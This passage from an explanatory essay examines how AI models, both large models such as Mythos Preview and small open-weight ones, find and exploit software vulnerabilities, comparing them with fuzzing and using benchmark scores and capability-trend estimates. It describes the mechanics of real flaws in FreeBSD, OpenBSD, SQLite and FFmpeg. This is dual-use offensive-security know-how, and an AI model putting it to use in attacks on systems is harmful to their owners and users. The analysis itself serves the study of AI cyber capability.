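| 8 | 9 | 3 hours |
| 1,024 | 30 | 84 seconds |
| 1,048,576 | 60 | less than a tenth of a second |

Finding the first 30 extra flaws takes about a thousand machines, and finding the next 30 takes about a million. An attacker who runs the same fuzzer as the defender on twice as many machines can expect to find only three flaws that the defender missed. Böhme and Falk give a similar example in which Google multiplies its machines by 100, finds five new critical bugs in a month and fixes them. An attacker with twice Google's new total would then have at most about a 15% chance of finding another critical bug in a month.

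This pattern is an empirical law that depends on how the flaws' rarities are distributed. It would fail if only one flaw were left, or if all the flaws were equally hard to trigger. It also holds only for a given fuzzer. When Böhme and Falk asked practitioners about their results, Cornelius Aschermann replied that better ways of changing inputs, and better feedback, can reduce the computation needed by orders of magnitude. A fuzzer that follows the grammar of a file format wastes fewer attempts on files the program will reject. Knowledge of the program can thus make inputs that trigger a rare flaw common among those the fuzzer tries, which adding machines cannot do.

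Miller's team had written that they could not even estimate how many bugs remained in a program. A formula that Alan Turing and the statistician I. J. Good developed answers a more modest question: how likely is the next input to show something new? Suppose we sort inputs by the path that each takes through the program. If *n* is the number of inputs so far, and *f* is the number of paths that exactly one of them has taken, then

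chance that the next input takes a new path ≈ *f* / *n*.

This is because, when we set aside one input, its path would be new compared with the rest only if no other input had taken it. That is true of *f* of the *n* inputs, and the next input should not be very different from a randomly chosen earlier one.

For example, if a fuzzer has run 10 million inputs and 20 paths have appeared exactly once, the chance that the next input takes a new path is about 2 in a million. At 1,000 inputs a second, a new path should appear about every eight minutes. If rare paths are spread like the flaws in the table, the number seen exactly once stays at about 20 as the run continues. After a billion inputs, the chance falls to about 2 in 100 million, and a new path takes about 14 hours to appear.

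The estimate is easy to misuse. A new path usually contains no flaw. The formula also assumes that the fuzzer keeps drawing inputs in the same way, but a coverage-guided fuzzer changes its behaviour whenever it adds an input to its collection. Shirai and colleagues cite work showing that earlier methods considerably underestimated the remaining risk in such runs. The estimate also covers only what this fuzzer is likely to find, so it can be close to zero even when the program has a serious flaw that someone reading the code would easily notice.

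### Two flaws that fuzzing missed

In 2024, an AI agent called Big Sleep found a flaw of this kind in SQLite, a widely used database program that people had fuzzed for years. Google Project Zero (2024), Google's team for finding zero-days, had built the agent with Google DeepMind. The team gave the agent, which ran on the language model Gemini 1.5 Pro, descriptions of recent changes to SQLite's code and asked it to look for related problems that the developers might not have fixed. An attacker could probably have exploited the flaw it found. The developers fixed it on the day they received the report, before the flaw reached an official release.

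SQLite identifies each column of a table by a number that is zero or higher, but it uses −1 as a special marker for the row's identifier. One function treated the marker as an ordinary column number and wrote to memory just before the start of its reserved space. The standard fuzzing targets had missed this because one did not include the extension that contained the function, and another contained an older version without the flaw.

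The team then tried to find the flaw by fuzzing with AFL. They used a target that did include the function and checked that the starting inputs contained the necessary keywords. After 150 processor-hours, AFL had not found the flaw. Adding the keywords to the fuzzer's dictionary did not solve the problem either. The team concluded that the fuzzer would find the flaw quickly only if it started from an input very close to the one that causes the crash, because code coverage was a poor guide. As with the four-byte magic value, there were too few intermediate steps for the search to reward.

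Big Sleep worked differently. Its first test failed because its copy of SQLite lacked an extension the test needed, so it searched the code for a built-in alternative and wrote a new query. Its initial theory of the flaw was vague, and the query that crashed the program exposed a slightly different problem from the one it had been investigating. The agent then accurately explained the cause of the crash. It relied on broad knowledge of SQLite and on feedback from running the program, which is consistent with Ptacek's and Heelan's arguments.

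However, this showed only a modest advantage over fuzzing. The descriptions of recent changes gave the agent a starting point, although the flaw was only loosely related to the change that led the agent to it. AFL is also poorly suited to database queries, because most random changes to a query produce text that SQLite rejects. The Big Sleep team thought in 2024 that a fuzzer designed for the particular program would probably be at least as effective at finding vulnerabilities.

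Stronger evidence came in 2026, when Carlini and colleagues used Mythos Preview to search FFmpeg, a library that processes video for nearly every major service and is one of the most heavily fuzzed programs in the world. The model found a 16-year-old vulnerability in the code for H.264, a common video format. FFmpeg divides each picture into pieces and keeps a table of which piece owns each small block. A special number in the table means "no owner". Real videos use only a handful of pieces, but the program did not limit how many a file could contain. If a picture had enough pieces, the program would give one of them the special number. It would then treat an empty position as part of the picture and write outside its memory.

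Here too, a fuzzer would have had little to guide it. A picture with a thousand pieces probably runs much the same code as one with ten, so a coverage-guided fuzzer would get no signal that it was approaching the extreme case. Someone who understands that the number has two meanings can test that case directly. The underlying mistake dated from 2003, and a rewrite in 2010 made it dangerous. Human reviewers had also missed it since then, as others had missed the FreeBSD flaw.

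Carlini and colleagues do not consider this flaw critical, because it lets an attacker write only a few bytes and would be hard to exploit. It was one of several that the model found in FFmpeg over several hundred runs, which cost about $10,000 in total. The model also found bugs beyond FFmpeg. The same team ran Mythos Preview once on each of about 7,000 entry points in projects from OSS-Fuzz's collection. This produced 595 crashes at the two lowest of five severity levels. On ten fully patched targets, the model took complete control of what the program did next.

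In both SQLite and FFmpeg, fuzzers lacked an understanding of what a number stood for. That is knowledge about programming, and neither case required much knowledge of the world outside the code. But both agents ran on general-purpose models, so the two cases don't show whether a narrower system could have found the flaws.

### Language models that write fuzzing targets

Engineers can combine the two methods by having a language model write fuzzing targets, the code that connects a fuzzer to the program it tests. This work used to require a person. Google began using models to write and improve fuzzing targets in 2023. Infosecurity Magazine's *Google OSS-Fuzz Harnesses AI to Expose 26 Hidden Security Vulnerabilities* reports that this had uncovered 26 new vulnerabilities by November 2024. One had been in the encryption library OpenSSL for about two decades. The fuzzer still found these flaws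 by its usual blind search, after a model had connected it to the right code.

Existing fuzz targets can also miss flaws. FuzzingBrain's *What Changed Since the Last Campaign* lists 62 vulnerabilities in 26 projects, most of them found by auditing existing OSS-Fuzz targets. Repairing broken targets exposed two old library bugs, including one that had been in OpenSSL for 25 years. With working targets, fuzzers could therefore have found some of the flaws that went undetected through decades of fuzzing, so a flaw's age is a poor measure of how much intelligence it takes to find.

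Combining a model with a fuzzer is also cheaper than having the model reread all the code. Kilian and Ingram (2026) write in *From Finding to Fixing* that continuous scanning with the most capable models costs too much for most open-source projects and often produces many false positives. Fuzzing produces almost none, because each report comes with an input that makes the program fail. A model can use its understanding of the program once, to write the fuzz target, and the fuzzer can then test every new version for little more than the price of electricity.

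## Small and large models tested on the same flaws

Anthropic announced its model Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. Carlini and colleagues reported that it could find and exploit zero-days in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic gave access only to selected companies and open-source developers, through a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could repair their software before similar models became widely available.

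That plan assumed that few other models could do the same work. Within two days, Stanislav Fort disputed this in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*. He had shown some of the flaws Anthropic publicised to small, cheap models, which recovered much of the same analysis. He concluded that the harness matters more than the model. If he is right, at least part of hacking needs much less general ability than Mythos Preview has.

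Both sides had a commercial interest in the result. Anthropic sells access to large models, and Fort is the founder and chief scientist of AISLE, whose system finds and patches vulnerabilities. AISLE claimed in June that it outperformed Mythos in several tests, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026).

### Two flaws and eight models

One of the flaws was the 17-year-old one in FreeBSD, in code that lets computers share files over a network. A function copies part of an incoming message into a space of 128 bytes, of which 32 are already in use, without checking that the new data fits in the other 96. The photograph viewer had the same kind of flaw, but this code runs in the kernel, and a stranger can send the message from anywhere on the internet.

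The other flaw was 27 years old and was in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. It let a stranger crash any OpenBSD machine that answered network connections. Computers number the bytes they send one another, and the numbers start again from zero after about 4.3 billion, as the hours on a clock start again after 12. To decide which of two numbers came first, OpenBSD in effect took the shorter way around the clock from one to the other.

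On a clock face, this rule correctly puts 1 before 3. But it also puts 8 before 1, because going from 8 to 1 takes five hours forwards and seven backwards. Since 8 is five hours forwards from 3, the rule puts 8 both before 1 and after 3. The OpenBSD code was safe only if no number could meet both conditions, and a missing check elsewhere let a stranger supply one that did. The missing check looks harmless until the reader works out how the comparison behaves for numbers that are far apart.

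Fort gave eight small or cheap models the FreeBSD function by itself, with a single prompt and no tools. He told them that the function handled data from the network and that the length came from the incoming message, and asked them to look for vulnerabilities. All eight found the overflow and rated it serious. The smallest, OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-20b, uses 3.6 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) for each token it produces. It cost $0.11 per million tokens.

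The models differed sharply on the OpenBSD code. Only GPT-OSS-120b, which uses 5.1 billion parameters per token, recovered the full chain of reasoning, and it proposed essentially the same fix as OpenBSD's developers. Kimi K2 recovered part of the chain. Qwen3 32B had scored the severity of the FreeBSD flaw perfectly, but it called the OpenBSD code robust.

Fort describes these abilities as "jagged", meaning that they don't improve steadily with a model's size or price. He also tried more than 25 models on a short program that looks open to a common attack on databases but isn't. The program puts the user's text into a list, then sends a different item from the list to the database. GPT-OSS-20b traced this correctly, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 and most of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 models did not. GPT-OSS-120b, the best model on the OpenBSD flaw, also failed. One snippet is a poor basis for ranking models,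 especially since Fort thinks it was almost certainly in their training data, but it seems that much larger models can fail at simple tracing.

The bigger difficulty is that Fort already knew which function to ask about. Mythos Preview reached the FreeBSD function after scanning hundreds of files for several hours. To find the OpenBSD flaw, Carlini and colleagues ran their harness about a thousand times, which cost just under $20,000 in total and also found several dozen other problems. The run that found this flaw cost less than $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run it would be. Fort's prompts cost a tiny fraction of that because he didn't have to search. He says his tests are narrower than a search of a whole codebase, but argues that a good harness would isolate the relevant code in the same way.

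### The same code after the repair

After Fort published his results, a reader named Chase Brower gave GPT-OSS-20b the repaired FreeBSD function, and the model still reported a vulnerability. Fort called this a very fair test and ran six of his models three times each on both versions:

| Model | Flawed version: runs that reported the flaw | Repaired version: runs that called it safe |
|---|---|---|
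| GPT-OSS-120b | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Qwen3 32B | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| Codestral 2508 | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| GPT-OSS-20b | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Kimi K2 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

The models were right in all 18 runs on the flawed version but raised 12 false alarms in 18 runs on the repaired one. Three of them reported a flaw every time, so their answers didn't distinguish the two versions. Fort thinks his prompt may have made the models more likely to report a flaw. In some false alarms, the model's explanation was that the length could be negative, which the variable's type rules out.

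Specificity, the share of safe code that a tool correctly identifies as safe, was only 33% on this function. Most safe code should be easier to judge than a repaired function, which looks very much like a flawed one. But safe code is so much more common than flawed code that even a low rate of false alarms can produce far more false alarms than real findings.

Suppose that a codebase has 10,000 functions, that 10 of them are flawed, and that a tool reports all 10. It will also report some of the 9,990 safe ones, so

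share of reports that are right = 10 / (10 + 9,990 × (1 − specificity)).

| Specificity | False alarms | Share of reports that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 33% | about 6,660 | 0.15% |
| 95% | about 500 | 2% |
| 99% | about 100 | 9% |
| 99.9% | about 10 | 50% |

When a tool has a specificity of 95%, 98% of its reports are wrong. If someone needs half an hour to reject each false alarm, the 500 false alarms take more than six working weeks. Missing some flaws harms the quality of the list less than raising false alarms does. At 99.9% specificity, a tool that finds only 5 of the 10 flaws produces a list that is one-third right, which is much better than the list from a tool that finds all 10 at 99%. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) also points out that anyone can cheaply prompt a model to find a "problem", while the maintainers bear the expense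 of dealing with the report.

A crash detector can filter out such false alarms, but it needs an input that triggers the error. Producing that input is harder than pointing at a suspicious line, and Fort's tests did not require the models to produce one.

### Searching a whole kernel with a cheap model

Fort then tried to show that a small model could do the searching as well. Fort, in *System Over Model*, describes nano-analyzer, a scanner that he built as a single program of about 1,700 lines. It makes no attempt to guess which files matter, whereas Mythos Preview ranked files from 1 to 5 by how likely they were to contain interesting bugs and began with the most promising. Nano-analyzer puts every file through the same three stages:

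1. A model writes a short briefing on the file, covering where outside data enters and which pieces of memory have a fixed size.
2. The model reads the file again with this briefing and lists possible vulnerabilities.
3. The model reviews each suspicion several times, with the results of text searches through the rest of the code, and a final call to a model decides whether to keep it.

The scanner never runs the code it examines. Fort used it with GPT-5.4-nano, OpenAI's cheapest model at the time, to scan the whole FreeBSD kernel, about 35,000 files and 7.5 million lines. The scan took ten hours. This scan, a scan of OpenBSD, and all his other tests of the scanner cost less than $100 in total.

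Hundreds of suspected flaws remained after the third stage. Fort sorted them by the scanner's confidence and examined the top 30 to 40 with the help of coding assistants. Several were real. A FreeBSD maintainer confirmed a bug in the same part of the kernel as the famous flaw. Fort also reported a memory error that appeared to be about 26 years old, and FreeBSD's security team was still assessing its severity. The scan is the best evidence here that a small model can discover flaws without a hint about where to look, though Fort's prompts specified which kinds of mistake to look for. He relied on other tools and his own judgement to separate the real flaws from the rest.

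Fort also ran six models through the scanner on the file that had contained the famous flaw. Three of them had taken part in his test on the repaired function. Those three had detected the flaw in 9 of 9 runs when he gave them the function alone, but did so in only 6 of 9 runs with the scanner. On the repaired code, the scanner raised their correct answers from 5 of 9 to 8 of 9. The models therefore missed the flaw more often with the scanner but falsely reported it less often, as one would expect from a stage meant to reject weak suspicions. The improvement on the repaired code looks larger than it is, because Fort counted only reports of this flaw and not false alarms about other parts of the file.

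### An independent rerun

In *System Over Model, Tested*, a security researcher who writes as clearbluejar repeated the experiment with GPT-OSS-20b and Google's Gemma 4 31B, two open-weight models that run on a single consumer graphics card. The target was the directory containing the FreeBSD flaw, which has about 50 files and 20,000 lines. Clearbluejar sells a course on building such harnesses, so this reply too comes from someone with an interest in showing that they work.

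With Gemma, the scanner listed 157 suspected defects and kept 30. Clearbluejar checked all of them against the source code and found one real defect, unrelated to the famous flaw. Gemma had examined the right function but reported a length check that wasn't there, so the scanner dropped the flaw before the review stage. With GPT-OSS-20b, the scanner kept 21 findings and again discarded the flaw, which the model had rated valid in one round of review and uncertain in the other two.

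Both misses were partly bad luck. When clearbluejar ran Gemma on the file 17 more times, it found the flaw every time. GPT-OSS-20b's finding passed review in 11 of 14 further attempts. Both models could find the flaw, but a single run did not reliably show this. The false positives were the more lasting problem, since a reader would have had to check 30 reports to find any real flaws.

Clearbluejar then added a stage to the harness without changing the model. For each finding, the model had to trace the suspect code back to where outside data enters and check whether an outsider controlled the value. This cut Gemma's findings from 30 to 5 and GPT-OSS-20b's from 21 to 4. When clearbluejar supplied the finding about the famous flaw, the new stage kept it in all five runs. Most of the other remaining findings still looked like false alarms, but there were few enough for a person to read.

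This is good evidence that a harness can remove some of a small model's false alarms, but weaker evidence about searching for unknown flaws. Clearbluejar chose a directory of 50 files knowing that it contained the flaw, and designed the extra stage after reading the false alarms it was meant to remove. A fairer test would finalize the harness first, then run it on a large codebase whose flaws nobody involved had seen.

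### Different models in the same harness

Fort's comparisons between a small model in his harness and Mythos Preview in Anthropic's can't separate the effect of the model from that of the harness. Carlini and colleagues kept the procedure the same and changed only the model. They also ran two older models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, on the same 7,000 or so entry points as Mythos Preview. The table gives the crashes by severity, from tier 1 to tier 5, which means complete control of the program:

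| Severity of crash | Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, each | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1 and 2 | 150 to 175 at tier 1 and about 100 at tier 2 | 595 in total |
| Tiers 3 and 4 | 1 | a handful |
| Tier 5 | 0 | 10 |

Part of this result fits Fort's account. Sonnet 4.6 is cheaper than Opus 4.6 but caused about as many crashes. Mythos Preview caused at least twice as many as either, a substantial improvement, but the older models might have matched that number with more runs. The difference at the top of the scale is of another kind, because neither older model produced a crash above tier 3.

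The Firefox experiment tested only exploit development. According to hugobowne's summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the company's report on the model's abilities and risks, each model was given 50 kinds of crash that Opus 4.6 had already found in Firefox's JavaScript engine. It had five attempts at each, or 250 in all. To succeed, it had to read a secret and copy it elsewhere, which it could do only by running its own code. Mythos Preview succeeded in 181 attempts (72.4%), compared with 0.8% for Opus 4.6. The successes are attempts, not separate flaws, and the test left out the browser's sandbox and other outer defences.

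The same models differ much less in their ability to reproduce known flaws. CyberGym tests whether a model can trigger known vulnerabilities in real software. Over its 1,507 tasks, hugobowne gives scores of 65% for Sonnet 4.6, 67% for Opus 4.6 and 83% for Mythos Preview. Opus 4.6 could therefore trigger most of the known flaws in the test, though it could exploit hardly any of those in Firefox.

ExploitBench found the same division in a different browser, using 41 known flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. Anthropic reports that every model tested could reach or trigger the flaws. Mythos Preview turned 21 of them into exploits that ran the attacker's code, and no other model did this for any flaw in the standard harness. One other model did it for 2 flaws with a proprietary harness. A better harness evidently helped, but much less than a better model. Mythos Preview is also about seven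 months ahead of the previous trend on Epoch AI's index of about fifteen cybersecurity tests, most of which measure exploit development.

These experiments show that better models do better with the same help, but they don't show how far a really small model would get with the best help available. All the models in the crash and Firefox comparisons were large commercial ones, and none of the experiments ran GPT-OSS-20b in Anthropic's harness or Mythos Preview in AISLE's.

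### Open-weight models reach the same level

Within months, anyone could download a model that was nearly as good at exploit development. The Chinese company Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August 2026. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that the company delayed releasing the model's parameters by two weeks to test and strengthen its safety controls. *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) compared it with Mythos Preview at building complete exploits. GLM-5.3 succeeded in 12% of 410 attempts, against 14% for Mythos Preview. With this many attempts, the gap could easily be due to chance. The 14% is a share of attempts, so it does not conflict with Mythos Preview's 21 out of 41 on ExploitBench, where each exploited flaw is counted once, however many attempts it took.

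Fasano and colleagues work at Anthropic, which had an interest in warning about a rival's freely available model, but their result fits a wider pattern. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that two earlier open-weight models performed about as well on its hacking tests as closed models released four to seven months before them. For most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months.

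GLM-5.3 is open but very large, with about 700 billion parameters according to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*, so it does not show that small models can develop exploits. It also remained behind Anthropic's newer Mythos 5 in the same two respects as older models had been behind Mythos Preview. eWeek reports that GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% on ExploitBench and completed 130 tasks in a six-hour version of ExploitGym, compared with 78.0% and 247 tasks for Mythos 5. The two models were level on CyberGym, where they only had to reproduce flaws.

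GLM-5.3's history shows that parameter count matters less than one might think. noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) quotes Z.ai as saying that the model uses the same base as its predecessor, GLM-5.2, and that every gain came from post-training, the training a model receives after it has learned to predict text. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, had rated GLM-5.2 similar to Opus 4.6 at hacking. Japan's AI Safety Institute found that GLM-5.3 was more than twice as good as GLM-5.2 at developing exploits, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). A jump rather like the one from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview therefore required no increase in size. Whether the extra training improved GLM-5.3 only at hacking or at everything matters more than size does for the claim that hacking needs less general intelligence.

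### What small models can do at each stage

Small models are best at recognising a flaw in code they are shown. A model that runs on a home computer can usually recognise a common memory error like the one in FreeBSD. Most small models fail when the flaw depends on several facts that are harmless separately, as in OpenBSD. The exception, GPT-OSS-120b, was neither the largest nor the most expensive model in the test. Because all of these are general-purpose language models, their success shows only that recognising a flaw takes less general ability than the best models have.

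A small model can also search a codebase, because a script can make it read every file, which makes up for some of the judgement it lacks about where to look. This works for flaws that show up within one file and belong to a familiar class. Fort tried nano-analyzer on vulnerabilities that AISLE's main system had found in OpenSSL, and it detected only a handful of them reliably. On the one he chose as the most reliably detected, GPT-5.4 succeeded in all three runs and GPT-5.4-nano in one of three. Some others were not detected by any model, and he expects this method to miss many of AISLE's more complex logic flaws too. If the flaws that remain in well-tested software are mostly of that harder kind, having a small model read every file will become less useful each year.

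Small models most need help with rejecting false leads. That help can come from extra stages in the harness, a crash detector or a human reviewer. Mythos Preview was considerably better at the related task of rating a flaw's severity. Professional reviewers agreed exactly with its rating in 89% of 198 reports and were within one level of it in 98%. Even an actual crash may not be a new vulnerability, since many crashes can have the same cause and some causes are already known. noze notes that in one search by the researchers who made CyberGym, 759 crashes led to only 9 confirmed zero-days after people had sorted through them.

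Judging how serious a flaw is can require trying to exploit it. Carlini and colleagues say they might have dismissed the FreeBSD flaw based on the source code alone, because a standard defence normally stops this kind of overflow. Mythos Preview's working exploit showed that the defence did not cover that function. A small model that can recognise the overflow but not exploit it would not have settled whether the flaw was serious.

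Small models have shown the least ability at exploit development. Fort told his models which defences were missing on FreeBSD and asked how an attacker might proceed, and they described plausible general strategies. He then pointed out that the obvious attack was too large for the space available. None of the models arrived at Mythos Preview's solution, though several suggested others that might have worked. Fort didn't run any of these suggestions. He thinks the gap would probably narrow with tools and repeated attempts, though these did little to help Opus 4.6 in Firefox. Carlini and colleagues note that an independent company got Opus 4.6 to exploit the same FreeBSD flaw only with human guidance, while Mythos Preview needed none.

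## Whether hacking skill rises with general ability

The models that developed the most exploits in these comparisons were also among the newest, and a new model is usually better than its predecessor at most things. Hacking skill may therefore depend on general ability, or the two may simply have improved at the same time. If hacking skill does depend on general ability, a model's hacking scores should roughly track its scores on other work, and developers should find it hard to raise or lower its hacking skill alone.

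### An index built from hacking tests

A single hacking test can't show progress over several years, because old models score close to zero on hard tests and new models get nearly full marks on easy ones. Epoch AI therefore combined about fifteen tests into the index that put Mythos Preview seven months ahead of the previous trend.

Epoch adapted the method from its general index of AI capability. That method gives each model an ability *A* and each test a difficulty *D* and a slope *s*, and assumes that

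expected score = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−*s*(*A* − *D*)</sup>).

A model scores 50% on a test whose difficulty equals its ability, and the slope sets how quickly the score rises with ability. A computer then looks for the values that best reproduce all the real scores.

This makes it possible to compare models that never took the same test. Suppose both tests have a slope of 1. An old model scores 50% on the easy test, a middle one scores 88% on the easy test and 50% on the hard one, and a new one scores 88% on the hard test. The middle model is then 2 units above the old one, and the new model is 2 units above the middle one. The formula predicts that the old model would score 12% on the hard test.

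To express a model's position in months, Epoch compared it with a straight-line trend that began in early 2025:

months ahead = (model's ability − ability on the line at that date) / monthly rise of the line.

The estimate for Mythos Preview has a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months.

Anthropic had expected its rivals to need 6 to 18 months to catch up with Mythos Preview. Within a month, Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reported that GPT-5.5 had completed AISI's 32-step simulated attack on a company in 2 of 10 attempts, compared with 3 of 10 for Mythos Preview. But GPT-5.5 did better than Mythos Preview on a range of capture-the-flag tasks, puzzles in which the solver breaks into a small system to retrieve a hidden piece of text.

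Epoch gives two reasons for the confusion. Some testers had used an early version of Mythos Preview, which was close to GPT-5.5. Many of the tests were also too easy to separate the models. AISI later tested the version Anthropic had given its partners. That version completed the simulated attack in 6 of 10 attempts, compared with 3 of 10 for GPT-5.5.

The highest achievable score on ExploitGym is uncertain. The test contains 898 vulnerabilities, but its makers estimate that an attacker could use only 60% to 70% of them to run code. Epoch therefore treats 65% as the maximum score, which raises Mythos Preview's score for its 157 exploits from 17% to 27%. Epoch says its results are not sensitive to this choice as long as the maximum is at least 50%.

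Epoch says that the tests mostly measure how well a model can construct exploits. In ExploitBench and ExploitGym, the model receives a description of a flaw and has to exploit it. In the capture-the-flag puzzles and simulated networks, the model has to find weaknesses itself, but it gets credit for what it achieves by exploiting them. Anthropic's SCONE-Bench, a set of 405 smart contracts (programs that hold and move cryptocurrency), also requires both finding and exploiting flaws. Mythos Preview exploited every contract it tried, but thieves had already robbed all of these contracts between 2020 and 2025, so the model may have read about some of the attacks. Epoch knows of no test of discovery in source code that still distinguishes between the best models. Its seven-month figure is therefore weak evidence about discovery, the part of hacking that fuzzers and small models do best.

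The index also contains only security tests. It shows that Mythos Preview was better at hacking than earlier models would have led one to expect, but the model may have exceeded expectations by just as much in other work.

### How quickly the tasks get longer

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures progress in a unit that hacking can share with other work: the time a task takes a human expert. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task at which it should succeed half the time. METR pays skilled people to do the tasks, has the model attempt each one several times, and fits a curve that can be written as

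chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t* / *h*)<sup>*k*</sup>).

Here *t* is the time a human needs, *h* is the 50% horizon, and *k* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If *h* is two hours and *k* is 1, the model has an 80% chance of completing a task that takes a person half an hour. The horizon measures difficulty, not the time the model spends, which is usually several times shorter.

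Others have applied the method to hacking. *AI task length horizons in offensive cybersecurity* (Peters, 2025) uses five sets of tasks that take experts between half a second and 25 hours. In July 2025 the best models had a 50% horizon of six minutes. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* describes a later study that Lyptus Research, an AI safety firm, ran with ten security professionals. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* uses the institute's own tasks and the stricter 80% horizon.

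For software work, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives the long-run trend, and the forum post *METR have released Time Horizons 1.1* gives the faster one since 2023. The estimates compare as follows:

| Work | Estimate | Period | Time for the horizon to double |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking | Peters | five years to mid-2025 | about 5 months |
| Hacking | Lyptus | since 2019 | 9.8 months |
| Hacking | Lyptus | since 2024 | 5.7 months |
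| Hacking, 80% horizon | AISI | since late 2024 | 4.7 months |
| Software | METR | since 2019 | about 7 months |
| Software | METR | since 2023 | 4.3 months |
| Software, 80% horizon | AISI, from METR's data | since late 2024 | 4.2 months |

The two 80% estimates are the fairest to compare, because they use the same threshold and cover nearly the same period. At those rates, the horizon grows about sixfold a year in hacking and sevenfold in software. When AISI left out one model at a time, its hacking estimate ranged from 4.1 to 5.0 months, which includes the software figure. Models have not been improving noticeably faster at hacking than at software work, and judging by Lyptus's figures, they may have improved more slowly.

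Both AISI figures leave out Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, which far exceeded the hacking trend. Mythos Preview also seems to have been above the software trend, because adding it to METR's data shortens the doubling time from 4.2 months to 4. So at least part of its jump in hacking extended to other programming work.

Equal growth rates don't show which skill is ahead, since both could double every five months while one stayed years ahead of the other. Opus 4.6 allows a rough comparison. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives the model's 50% horizon on METR's software tasks as about 12 hours. On Lyptus's hacking tasks, its horizon was about three hours. Taken literally, these figures put hacking two doublings behind software, or nearly a year at Lyptus's rate.

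Much of that gap may come from how much computation the testers allowed. Lyptus gave each attempt two million tokens. It also tested GPT-5.3 Codex, which performs as well as Opus 4.6 on these tasks. The summary *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons* reports that this model's horizon rose from 3.1 hours to 10.5 when Lyptus allowed ten million tokens for the tasks the model had failed. The software figure is also very uncertain, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours.

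Three hours of hacking and three hours of programming are also not necessarily equally difficult. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), ErnestScribbler recalculated METR's results under different assumptions about the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. But if the human times were systematically wrong by as much as individuals differ from one another, the horizons would change by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Errors of that size in opposite directions in the two fields could close or reverse a fourfold gap between them.

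The time-horizon scale is uneven too. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 26 AI models on 228 tasks and found that tasks taking people between two and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for the models. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. The hacking horizons of 2025 were mostly in the two-to-30-minute range. If hacking tasks behave like METR's, some of the rapid growth in hacking horizons in that period came from the uneven scale.

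These tests are now too easy to measure the full ability of the best models. AISI's hacking set has only six tasks of eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, even with a limit of 2.5 million tokens. METR's older set became unreliable above 16 hours. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's latest update, adds much longer tasks and some that require judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some abilities are still improving exponentially but that models remain weaker at judgement than at coding. In one task, models designed new tests for AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of the tests useful.

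METR's software suite is a poor measure of general ability. It consists mainly of software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks, so the comparison with hacking skill includes some hacking tasks on both sides. METR has found similar exponential trends in other fields, but expects time horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work.

### Scores across models

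Across many models, hacking scores probably correlate strongly with scores in unrelated fields such as law or medicine, but this would be weak evidence that hacking depends on general ability. Developers have trained successive models with more computing power and better methods, so even two skills with nothing in common would both have improved. Children's shoe sizes and vocabularies are correlated for a similar reason, since both increase with age.

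A better check would compare models with the same general score. If their hacking scores still differed a lot, hacking would depend on something besides general ability. The choice of test would matter, because a small difference in ability can produce a very large gap in scores on a test of the right difficulty.

*SEC-bench Pro* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) collects 344 known flaws in two browser engines and the Linux kernel. An agent had to produce an input that triggered each flaw. GPT-5.5 solved 58% of the tasks, while the open-weight model GLM-5 solved less than 4% (13 tasks). On Lyptus's tasks, GLM-5 was only 5.7 months behind the best closed models of the time. GPT-5.5 is newer than those models and ran in a different harness, so not all of the gap is due to ability. But these tasks are hard enough that a model half a year behind could fail nearly all of them.

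Counting only complete successes can exaggerate differences in the same way. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish AISI's 32-step attack. It completed an average of 22 steps in AISI's first tests, but Opus 4.6 had already averaged 16. The averages show a large improvement in an existing ability, which looked like a sudden new ability to people who counted only finished attacks.

Some well-regarded general-purpose models have scored zero on CyScenarioBench, where a model succeeds only if it carries out a complete attack. In results collected by Epoch, Mythos 5 scored 36.7%, Mythos Preview 29.2% and Opus 4.8 16.6%, while Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Meta's Muse Spark scored zero. A complete attack requires planning and recovering from mistakes over many steps, as other long tasks do. The results suggest that carrying out a whole attack takes considerable general ability, even if recognising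 a flaw does not. However, the scores come from different companies' reports, and the companies may have given their models different amounts of help.

### What happens when developers change the training

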